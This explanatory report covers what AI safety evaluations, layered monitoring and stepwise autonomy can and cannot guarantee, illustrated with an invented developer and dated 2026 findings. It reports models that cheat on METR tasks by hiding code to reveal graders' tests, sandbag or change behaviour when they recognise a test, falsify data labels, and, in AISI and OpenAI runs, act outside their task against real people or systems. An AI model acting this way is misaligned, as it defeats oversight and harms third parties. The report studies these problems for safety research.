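# What evaluation, monitoring and graduated autonomy can guarantee when AI developers compete

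## What the three safeguards are and what they are asked to do

Frontier AI developers are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their newest models write and run code, operate other software, and work for hours or days on one task without a person checking each step. Such a model can do serious damage if someone directs it to, or if it pursues a goal its developers never intended. Developers rely heavily on three safeguards against this: evaluation (testing a model before relying on it), monitoring (watching it while it works) and graduated autonomy (widening its freedom to act in steps). All three take time or computing power, and the developers using them are competing to build and sell the best model.

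### Before use, during use, and from one step to the next

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, under conditions the tester chooses. A capability evaluation might measure whether a model can break into a computer network. A behaviour evaluation might measure whether it does so without permission when a task gives it a reason to. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes the usual methods, which are fairly simple. Evaluators send the model harmful requests and note whether it refuses, offers a safe alternative or helps. In red-teaming, researchers try to get round the model's safeguards with misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning. Single-question tests reveal less about a model that works through many steps. Developers still do much of the testing themselves.

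Developers use evaluation results to decide whether to go ahead with a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company will not deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, the company also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Other developers have similar policies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that developers typically plan evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment.

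Monitoring means watching a model's actions, outputs or chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts) while it works, in order to detect harm and stop it. A large developer has too much of this material for people to read, so it filters in layers. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes OpenAI's version: automatic probes look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity, other models review its reasoning and tool use, investigating agents read the full transcript, and human responders take over if a case seems to need them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces something concerning. If the alert points to a breach of a critical security boundary, staff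 have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

Graduated autonomy means giving a system more permissions, longer tasks or less supervision in steps, with each step justified by the record so far. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a sequence for a model the company designed to work on its own for very long periods. Staff with limited, monitored access saw unwanted behaviour that the company's evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations from the failures, strengthened both the model and the monitoring, and then restored limited access. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since, though this record is short and comes only from the company itself. The sequence still illustrates the basic argument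 that a mistake does less harm when the model's permissions are narrow, provided that someone notices it and the developer can still undo or contain the harm.

The safeguards therefore depend on one another. The developer uses evaluation to justify a first step in autonomy, then decides on the next step using the model's record from the first, which comes mostly from monitoring. If the monitors miss problems, the record looks better than it should, and the developer gives the model more autonomy based on bad information.

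### Misuse, misalignment and where the model runs

Misuse is harm that people do with a model. Misalignment means that the model itself pursues something its developers did not intend. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says that preventing the two takes different kinds of work. Stopping an attacker from using a model to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. Keeping control of a model depends on careful training, how well researchers can look inside the model, and the developer's willingness to hold it back.

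A clean test result gives more assurance against misuse than against misalignment, for reasons Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. To assess misuse, evaluators have to be better than attackers at drawing dangerous abilities out of a model, which is very hard in practice but is a clear standard. A misaligned model, however, might use abilities that no evaluator managed to draw out, and it might also underperform in the test on purpose. Both authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long been pessimistic about controlling advanced AI, but this part of their argument assumes only that a model could have more information than the tester about its own abilities.

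The difference also affects how much protection a developer gets from holding back a public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research, where the model runs in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments); internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work; and external deployment, where people and organisations outside the company get access. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The risk of misuse by outsiders rises most at external deployment, assuming that nobody steals the model first. Misalignment may become dangerous earlier, since Barnett and Thiergart point out that training a powerful misaligned model and using it internally could already lead to a loss of control. A developer that cancels a release but keeps using the model internally has dealt with most of the misuse risk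 but little of the misalignment risk.

Formal commitments do not always cover the risks of using models inside the company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which takes its definitions of covered models from American and European law, applies to models the company has deployed externally. It covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that come from circumventing oversight.

### Guarantees and evidence

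A safety guarantee is a claim that holds under stated assumptions, with a stated bound on error. Evidence gives reason to think a system is safe but doesn't provide such a bound. People in AI companies and governments often confuse the two, so a small worked example of a guarantee helps.

Suppose a developer gives a model 300 trial tasks and it does nothing dangerous in any of them. If the true chance of a dangerous failure were *p* per task, the chance of 300 clean results in a row would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For *p* = 1% that comes to about 5%. The developer can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below roughly 1% per task. This is a real guarantee, and it rests on several assumptions:

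- The trial tasks are a random sample of the tasks the model will meet in use.
- One result does not influence another.
- The model behaves the same way whether or not it is in a test.
- The testers notice every failure.

If one of these assumptions is false, the 1% bound is no longer justified, though the 300 clean results may still count as evidence. The sampling assumption fails most obviously because, as Barnett and Thiergart note, a score on a standard set of questions predicts scores on other questions from the same set, and real tasks do not come from such a set.

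The bound may also be far too loose to be useful. A model that performs 10,000 tasks a week with a failure rate just under 1% could fail nearly a hundred times a week. That might be tolerable if the failures were badly formatted reports, but clearly not if they were intrusions into another company's network. Lowering the bound to one in a million by the same method would take about three million trials without a failure.

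Engineers in other dangerous industries deal with this by writing safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. An acceptably safe system can still carry some risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean posing no unacceptable risk, and Amodei writes that developers can make the risks very small but never exactly zero. A safety case can contain guarantees, but it can also rest on evidence and judgement, and it is only as strong as the weakest step its conclusion depends on.

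Some of those links are currently weak for AI. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Cotra (2026) goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. She adds that when a company reports good results on an alignment benchmark (a standard test of whether a model behaves as intended), it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the model to do well on the benchmark. OpenAI's concession deserves some weight because a developer has commercial reasons to claim more. On misalignment, developers seem to have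 evidence of varying quality, but they do not yet have guarantees.

### A developer with a two-month lead

Calder, an invented developer, has just finished training a new model, and its closest rival is two months behind. Calder has set aside four weeks for testing and has a monitoring team. If the tests go well, staff will let the model work on real tasks inside the company, at first for a few hours at a time and later for several days. Calder will release the model publicly after that.

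Before the model starts on the hours-long tasks, the evaluations have to support two claims. The first, about capability, is that either the model cannot do certain very harmful things, even after testers have tried hard to get it to, or it can and Calder has protections to match. The second, about behaviour, is that the model stays within its permissions on tasks similar enough to the real ones for the result to apply to them. Four weeks of tests that consist mostly of single questions would provide little evidence for the second claim.

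The monitoring team has to show that it can catch a violation and stop it before it does damage. Calder could test this by staging violations and measuring how many the team catches and how quickly. The speed it needs depends on the harm. If an hour can pass between a suspicious act and a pause, monitoring may well stop an intrusion that takes a day, but it will do little about a database deletion that takes seconds. To prevent harms that fast, Calder has to block the action beforehand or keep the model away from the systems it could damage.

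Extending a model's tasks from hours to days also assumes that its record on short tasks is evidence of how it will behave on long ones. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that a long run gave a persistent model more chances to find a way round a restriction. A model could therefore complete several hundred afternoon-long tasks without trouble and still fail on the third day of a longer one. To justify the extension, Calder would need some long trials under tight restrictions, a reason to think that the failures of long runs resemble those of short ones, or confidence that its monitors would catch new kinds of failure.

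Each safeguard has its own drawback. If the rival keeps working at its usual speed and does less testing of its own, Calder's four weeks of testing use up close to half of its two-month lead, which is a little under nine weeks. If the tests turn up a fault and Calder stops for two weeks to fix it, less than three weeks of the lead remain. OpenAI says it paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A six-week stop instead would put the rival in front. That length is also realistic: Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), though Anthropic says no safety incident prompted the decision.

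Each week also uses up a larger share of Calder's remaining lead than the week before. The first takes about a ninth, and the seventh takes more than a third. The week in which the rival overtakes Calder brings a different kind of loss, because Calder no longer has the best model to sell.

Monitoring uses more computing power than time. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored models use while running, though this varies widely between kinds of work. On a fixed budget, Calder would get about a sixth less work from its model. Stepwise widening again takes time, and spending more money can only partly shorten the wait. Calder can start a hundred five-day runs at once, but it has to wait five days to learn what happens on the fifth.

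Calder could avoid delaying its own research by letting its researchers use the model during testing, and the public release would come no later. But internal use is where a misaligned model could first do harm, so Calder would be allowing that use before it had the evidence that was supposed to justify it.

### Why competition matters

Without a rival, Calder would lose a month of sales by testing for an extra month, and its customers would lose a month of use. With a rival, Calder also risks losing first place, and with it customers, recruits and influence over how the rest of the industry behaves. Because safeguards take time, a race makes them riskier for a developer to use. Researchers have formally modeled this trade-off, but the basic point doesn't depend on their models.

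How much Calder loses depends on what its rival does. If the rival also spends four weeks on testing, both companies release a month later and the gap between them stays at two months. A developer loses ground only by being more careful than its competitors, and it often can't see how careful they are. InfoCom reports that OpenAI describes its own pause in September 2026 as the kind of safety decision it has to make without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants common standards because of the competitive disadvantage of that pause. OpenAI is not a disinterested source, since a company that has slowed down for safety would like its rivals to do the same. But the complaint is widespread. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination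 to pace automated research* reports that more than 1,200 people from frontier AI companies signed a statement that every company and every country faces pressure not to slow down on its own.

Some people defend competition, including some who worry about its effects on safety. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, says that commercial competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Amodei accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real", but argues that companies also copy one another's good practices because recruits and customers reward those practices. He adds that this works best for the company in the lead, which gives a safety-minded developer like Calder another reason to move quickly.

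Calder's managers, and anyone who has to rely on their decision, thus face three questions. How much do the tests, the monitoring team and the stepwise plan guarantee, and how much do they only make likely? Could these safeguards replace slowing development until Calder understands its model better, or does the company need both, as *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) now argues the whole industry does? And if Calder and its rival, or their governments, could agree on a common level of caution, which safeguards would the companies still need, and for what?

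## What capability tests can and cannot establish

Suppose Calder, the invented developer, wants to know whether its new model can break into other companies' networks. Its testers build a practice network and tell the model to attack it. If the model gets in, they know it can break into that network. If it fails, they know only that it failed with the tools, instructions and time they gave it, and another team might get the same model to break in next month.

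A model that passes a capability test has at least the ability tested, but a model that fails may still have it. Testers can try to draw out more of a model's ability, which is called elicitation, by using better prompts, better tools or further training. Barnett and Thiergart argue that failures will remain inconclusive as long as testers infer ability from behaviour, because nobody has a principled way to tell when they have drawn out all of it.

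### What a success establishes

In late 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, obtained a lower bound on their ability to break into networks. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models in the title broke in on every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

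This result is a bound on the models' capability at one task under one set of conditions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists caveats from AISI's technical report. No security team was defending the network. AISI had turned off some of Windows's built-in protection because it worked badly in the simulation, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

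Other conditions may have held the models back. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI describing its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". That seems right about the models' ability, but the result could overstate or understate the damage they could do to a real company with staff watching the network.

### How much a failed test can miss

The best-known example of a misleading failure comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws in software. Meta's benchmark CyberSecEval 2 requires a model to exploit buffer overflows (flaws that let oversized input overwrite neighbouring memory). OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1, and Meta's researchers concluded that models of the time weren't likely to disrupt cyber attack or defence. Project Zero's Glazunov and Brand (2024) then gave the same model a code browser, a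 debugger, a Python interpreter and up to 16 steps per attempt. Its score rose to 0.71 with one attempt and 1.00 with ten.

Barnett and Thiergart report these figures as the share of vulnerabilities the model exploited (5%, then 71%, then 100%), but they are average scores on a benchmark that gives partial credit. If anything, this correction makes the original test look worse. Its prompt required an answer with no reasoning, and when Glazunov and Brand reran it with up to twenty attempts, every solution they got was partial. GPT-4 Turbo scored only 0.20 that way, so most of the improvement came from letting the model reason, use tools and check its work.

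Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, scored 0.26 with the new tools and twenty attempts. Its score rose to as much as 0.72 when the researchers added just one sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

Better tools can also produce scores that are too high. On a second set of problems, about more advanced memory flaws, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76, but some problems had an easy solution that their designers had not intended. After Glazunov and Brand removed that solution, the score fell to 0.55. A success sets a lower bound on the tested ability only if the model used that ability to succeed.

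In 2026 a tester could make a similar mistake by giving a model too little time. GPT-6 Astra's median solution of Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security. If AISI had stopped every run at 40 hours, it would have recorded at least half of those solutions as failures. AISI expects that better tools, a bigger budget or a human steering the model could improve the results.

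Testers sometimes have good reason to limit what a model can do during a test. In one cyber evaluation, AISI gave AI agents (models that act on their own through software tools) internet access to match what a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents used it to act against real people, which was outside their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter controls that followed. These controls were justified, but they could widen the gap between the capabilities testers observe and those an attacker with full internet access would get.

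### From "not shown" to "absent"

Developers still have to get from a failed test to a decision. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, describe the usual procedure. The developer lists the ways a model could cause serious harm and designs proxy tasks, which are safer stand-ins for the harmful ones. It then tries to get the model to do the proxy tasks. If the model succeeds, the developer holds back the release or stops training until it has dealt with the risk. If the model fails, the developer treats the dangerous ability as absent, which requires three assumptions:

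- The developer has thought of every route to harm that an attacker, or the model itself, could find.
- A model has to be able to do the proxy task in order to do the dangerous one.
- The testers drew out as much of the model's ability as anyone will later use, including the model.

The second assumption is easiest to see in biology. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes the reasoning developers have relied on: a model that does badly on a biology quiz could hardly help anyone make a bioweapon. This reasoning fails if someone could make the weapon without what the quiz tests. A model that passes the quiz isn't necessarily dangerous, but the reasoning no longer gives grounds for thinking it safe.

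AI models can approach expert scores on a new benchmark quickly. A biology benchmark called Lab-Bench came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on the benchmark's questions about correcting laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access.

All three assumptions are easier to defend when the risk is misuse, because the developer can give its testers advantages over human attackers, such as a version of the model without safety training and permission to train it further. With these advantages, testers can plausibly outdo amateurs, though perhaps not a well-funded state. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the advantages disappear if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

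Where the concern is misalignment, testers would have to get close to the true limit of what the model can do. Further training can bring out an ability when people have examples to train on, but nobody has examples of a kind of attack that has not been invented. This worry became less hypothetical when the two Astra models carried out original security research and devised new techniques on Zero Energy, which AISI had not seen on its earlier test networks. A model might also fail on purpose, which is a problem for tests of behaviour too.

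A test that doesn't find a dangerous ability is still some evidence that the model lacks it. Suppose Calder's staff initially put the chance that the model has some dangerous ability at 30%, and their testers would find it nine times out of ten if it were there. If the testers find nothing, the staff should lower their estimate to about 4%. If the testers would find it only half the time, the estimate should fall to about 18%. So the disagreement is largely about how reliably testers find the abilities a model has. Calder could measure this for familiar abilities by hiding one in a model and seeing whether its testers discover it, but it can't do the same for abilities nobody has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart want regulation to make developers publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and to stop development where the justification is inadequate.

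### The rule of three

Some tests measure how often a model does something dangerous, rather than whether it can. A clean record in these tests does put an upper bound on the rate, such as the 1% bound from 300 clean trials, and the bound for any number of trials is easy to derive.

If *p* is again the true chance of a failure per trial, the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of *n* clean trials in a row has fallen to 5%:

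(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If Calder runs 10,000 trials without a failure, it can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three. A rate just under that bound would produce about 300,000 failures over a billion uses. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but Calder can't establish that from 10,000 trials.

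A billion uses is a realistic figure. Jones, Tong and colleagues note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day.

Even this loose bound holds only if the trials are independent and come from the same distribution as real use, meaning the same mix of tasks, users and circumstances. Suppose Calder's 10,000 trials are 100 different tasks, each run 100 times, and whether the model fails depends almost entirely on the task. Calder then has closer to 100 independent trials, and the bound rises to 3%, which allows 30 million failures in a billion uses. Failures in real use are often dependent too, as when one person finds a prompt that gets past the safeguards and posts it online, and thousands of others copy it.

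Attackers and ordinary users both break the assumption that inputs in testing and in use come from the same distribution. Attackers search for inputs on which the model fails, and ordinary users give a new model work they would never have given the old one. When the distributions differ, the rule of three still bounds the failure rate on the test distribution, but not the failure rate in use.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

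A tester can learn more from a small sample by estimating how likely the model was to give a harmful answer to each query, as well as checking whether it did. A model that refuses a dangerous request once might comply if someone sent the same request ten thousand times. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer to a given query the query's elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many answers or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.

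The method then measures how this probability grows among the worst queries as the sample gets larger. As an invented example, suppose the worst query in a set of 100 gets a harmful answer one time in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst in a set of 1,000 gets one in ten thousand tries (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it keeps shrinking by the same fraction with each tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries would then get a harmful answer about one time in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one time in 60. A developer could therefore predict harmful answers before observing any.

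The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tried this on Anthropic's own models with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, and these occurred 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. A factor of ten in either direction is a wide margin, but the forecasts are still much more useful than a report of zero failures.

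They also forecast how often different instructions would lead a model to choose a misaligned action, such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown, with an average error of about five percentage points. These were multiple-choice questions, though, and the researchers acknowledge that a model's answers may not match what it does in open-ended work.

The method has been shown to work only for simulated deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the evaluation sets, whereas going from a thousand queries to a billion is a factor of a million. Each forecast also depends heavily on the ten worst queries in the sample. Most importantly, the researchers assumed that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt. So the method reduces the number of trials a tester needs, but it still relies on the harder of the two assumptions behind the rule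 of three.

### Warning signs and safety buffers

Developers also use tests to decide whether it is safe to train the next, more capable model. They can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so they look for precursor capabilities, which are easier abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. The gap between the two is called a safety buffer. If it is wide enough, the developer has time to prepare after detecting a precursor.

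Suppose Calder runs its tests each time its model's effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing, has grown fourfold. In the worst case, a precursor to a dangerous ability appears just after one test, and Calder doesn't see it until the next, at four times the compute. If the dangerous ability appears at six times the precursor's compute, Calder gets its warning with a little room to spare. If it appears at three times, the model already has the dangerous ability by the next test.

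Calder could test more often, but that only helps if a warning sign appears before the dangerous capability. Barnett and Thiergart argue that the two could appear together, for instance because some third development causes both. A better elicitation method could also raise both at once without new training. Something similar happened after GPT-4 Turbo's release, when Project Zero's tools raised its score on one set of tests from almost nothing to perfect.

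The record of such forecasts is mixed. After testing OpenAI's GPT-5, METR judged that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves and surviving without human control. That forecast seems to have held when METR later tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR found that the model's improvement was on trend and that no changes to its architecture or training incentives altered the risk.

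Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve its Zero Energy test. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. AISI had a warning sign in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI built harder tests in response, but it misjudged how quickly models would go from completing that attack to solving the harder tests. If specialists who had spent five months designing the test could be this wrong about the gap, a developer should probably not rely much on its own estimate of a safety buffer.

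### A measurement at its ceiling

A test can also stop working because the model has become too capable for it. METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon. METR gives a model software tasks, records how long each takes a skilled person, and calculates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol this way and found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated in the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

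| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Each of these has a flaw. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure could make the estimate too low. Counting it as a success gives credit for a different skill. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The 270-hour figure is also far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

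METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be correct. But evaluators test new models partly to catch departures from the trend, and here METR had to rely on the trend because it lacked a robust measurement.

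Other models cheat too. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks in July 2026 and caught all five.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) is METR's update from November, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models kept improving exponentially on some tasks but did worse where the work needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, for example, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

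Longer tasks let tests measure more capable models, but people can still misread the time-horizon scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking a person 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30, while above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A developer that measured its safety buffer in multiples of the time horizon could badly misjudge its size.

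Some critics think the horizons are too high. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can grade, and that OpenAI's data on its own research work show much shorter horizons and slower growth. This is a good reason not to read a 12-hour horizon as the ability to do any 12-hour job. But it doesn't provide the missing upper bound, because OpenAI's data record what models achieved with the tools and instructions its staff gave them. Like any failed test, they don't show what the models could have done with better ones.

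### What the tests are still good for

To guard against misuse, a developer can test a finished model before outsiders get access, then add protections or cancel the release if it has a dangerous ability. Thorough testing can find such an ability even if no one forecast when it would appear. Barnett and Thiergart agree that this approach could work in principle, but they think current testing falls well short of what it would take. The same test may come too late for misalignment, because the danger can begin before release.

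A positive result is useful against either risk because it sets the latest point at which a developer must act. Once a model has broken into a defended network in a test, nobody can reasonably argue that protections against such attacks are premature. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that developers should set their thresholds much lower than they would if tests were reliable, and then keep to them. When a model reaches a threshold, they expect economic and political pressure either to find a quick, incomplete fix or to dismiss the result because the science of evaluation is young.

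The National Cyber Security Centre didn't need to know the models' upper limit to act on the Zero Energy result. Engadget reports that it advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date and to take old systems offline. But public versions of the models already existed by then, and their guardrails, which AISI had switched off for the test, were protecting everyone else.

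## Tests of behaviour when the model can tell it is being tested

A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can do so, whether or not it recognised the test. Tests of behaviour are less conclusive when the model can recognise them. Calder wants to know whether its model will stay within its permissions on real work, and a test can show that only if the model behaves the same way in both settings. If the model behaves well only because it has recognised the test, it may still exceed its permissions on real work.

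Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, can make results misleading in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for measuring this ability, points out that a model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

### What can lie behind a good result

Suppose Calder leaves a password where the model can find it but has no permission to use it, and the model doesn't use it. Calder can't tell from this whether the model respects such limits everywhere or recognised the password as bait, because its actions would be the same in both cases.

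A model could also recognise a test of ability and fail it on purpose, which is called sandbagging. To the tester, this looks like a model that tried and couldn't do the task. According to Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report, as described in Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, a misaligned model might underperform to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce monitoring. A person could also instruct a model to underperform.

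An honest model may notice that a scenario is artificial and still do what it would have done anyway, so evaluation awareness isn't misbehaviour in itself. But a tester who sees only good behaviour can't tell this model from one that behaves well only in tests.

### How much a pass is worth

Suppose Calder's staff put the chance that their model is misaligned at 10% before testing. An aligned model would pass the test 95% of the time, failing occasionally through carelessness. Let *q* be the chance that a misaligned model would pass. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a model which has passed is misaligned:

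(0.10 × *q*) / (0.10 × *q* + 0.90 × 0.95)

| Chance that a misaligned model passes (*q*) | Chance of misalignment after a pass | Chance of misalignment after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.3% | 64% |
| 60% | 6.6% | 47% |
| 95% | 10% | 10% |

A pass is good evidence that a model is aligned if misaligned models usually fail the test, but the result is no evidence either way if they pass as often as aligned models do, however long or expensive the test was.

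Running more tests of the same kind may not help much. Suppose half of misaligned models recognise Calder's tests and pass 95% of the time, while the other half don't and pass 20% of the time. One pass lowers the chance of misalignment to 6.3%. Ten passes rule out nearly all the misaligned models that don't recognise the tests, but none of those that do, so the chance settles at about 5.3%. If Calder treated the ten passes as independent evidence, it would wrongly put the chance below 0.1%.

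Nobody knows *q* for a real model. Evidence about evaluation awareness matters because it suggests how high *q* might be.

### How often models recognise tests

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported how often models wrote in their chain of thought that they might be in a test. Apollo's Hobbhahn explains in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that this rate rose from 2% at an early checkpoint to 20.6% at a late one in one experimental training run. The run focused on capabilities, so the model's awareness of being tested apparently grew without anyone training it to do well on tests of behaviour.

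Some newer models express awareness of being tested more often. Apollo's findings on GPT-6 Astra appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model. Astra expressed awareness in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo had only three days for testing, and it concluded that, with awareness so high, low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

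*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI found still more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than the company's earlier models did. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes Chinese models going from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

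These rates count only what models write down. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues also measured whether OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could identify a test when asked. On tests for scheming (covertly pursuing misaligned goals), GPT-5.2 mentioned being in a test in 26.8% of its runs. When the researchers showed the transcripts to a fresh copy of the model and asked it directly, it identified 99.99% as tests. The model could easily have been thinking about the test silently in the other runs, though this result doesn't prove that it was. Business Standard reports that Anthropic also accepts that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

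### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Some evidence suggests that many models that write "this may be a test" don't act any differently. OpenAI had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol redo the last step of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, though Astra showed awareness of being tested more often (9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8%). When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had shown awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, although unstated awareness still could.

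peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested the effect more directly by adding one line to a task on which Anthropic's models tended to cheat. The line told the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. For Fable 5.2, the rate fell from 34% to 7%. This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, the added line was the only difference between the two conditions, so it is good evidence that recognition can now change what at least one model does.

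Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which OpenAI's Hsu and Arnesen examined whether six models respected warnings, such as a message denying them access. They compared the models' behaviour in a test with their behaviour in similar situations in real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, even though they mentioned being tested far more often in the test than in real use.

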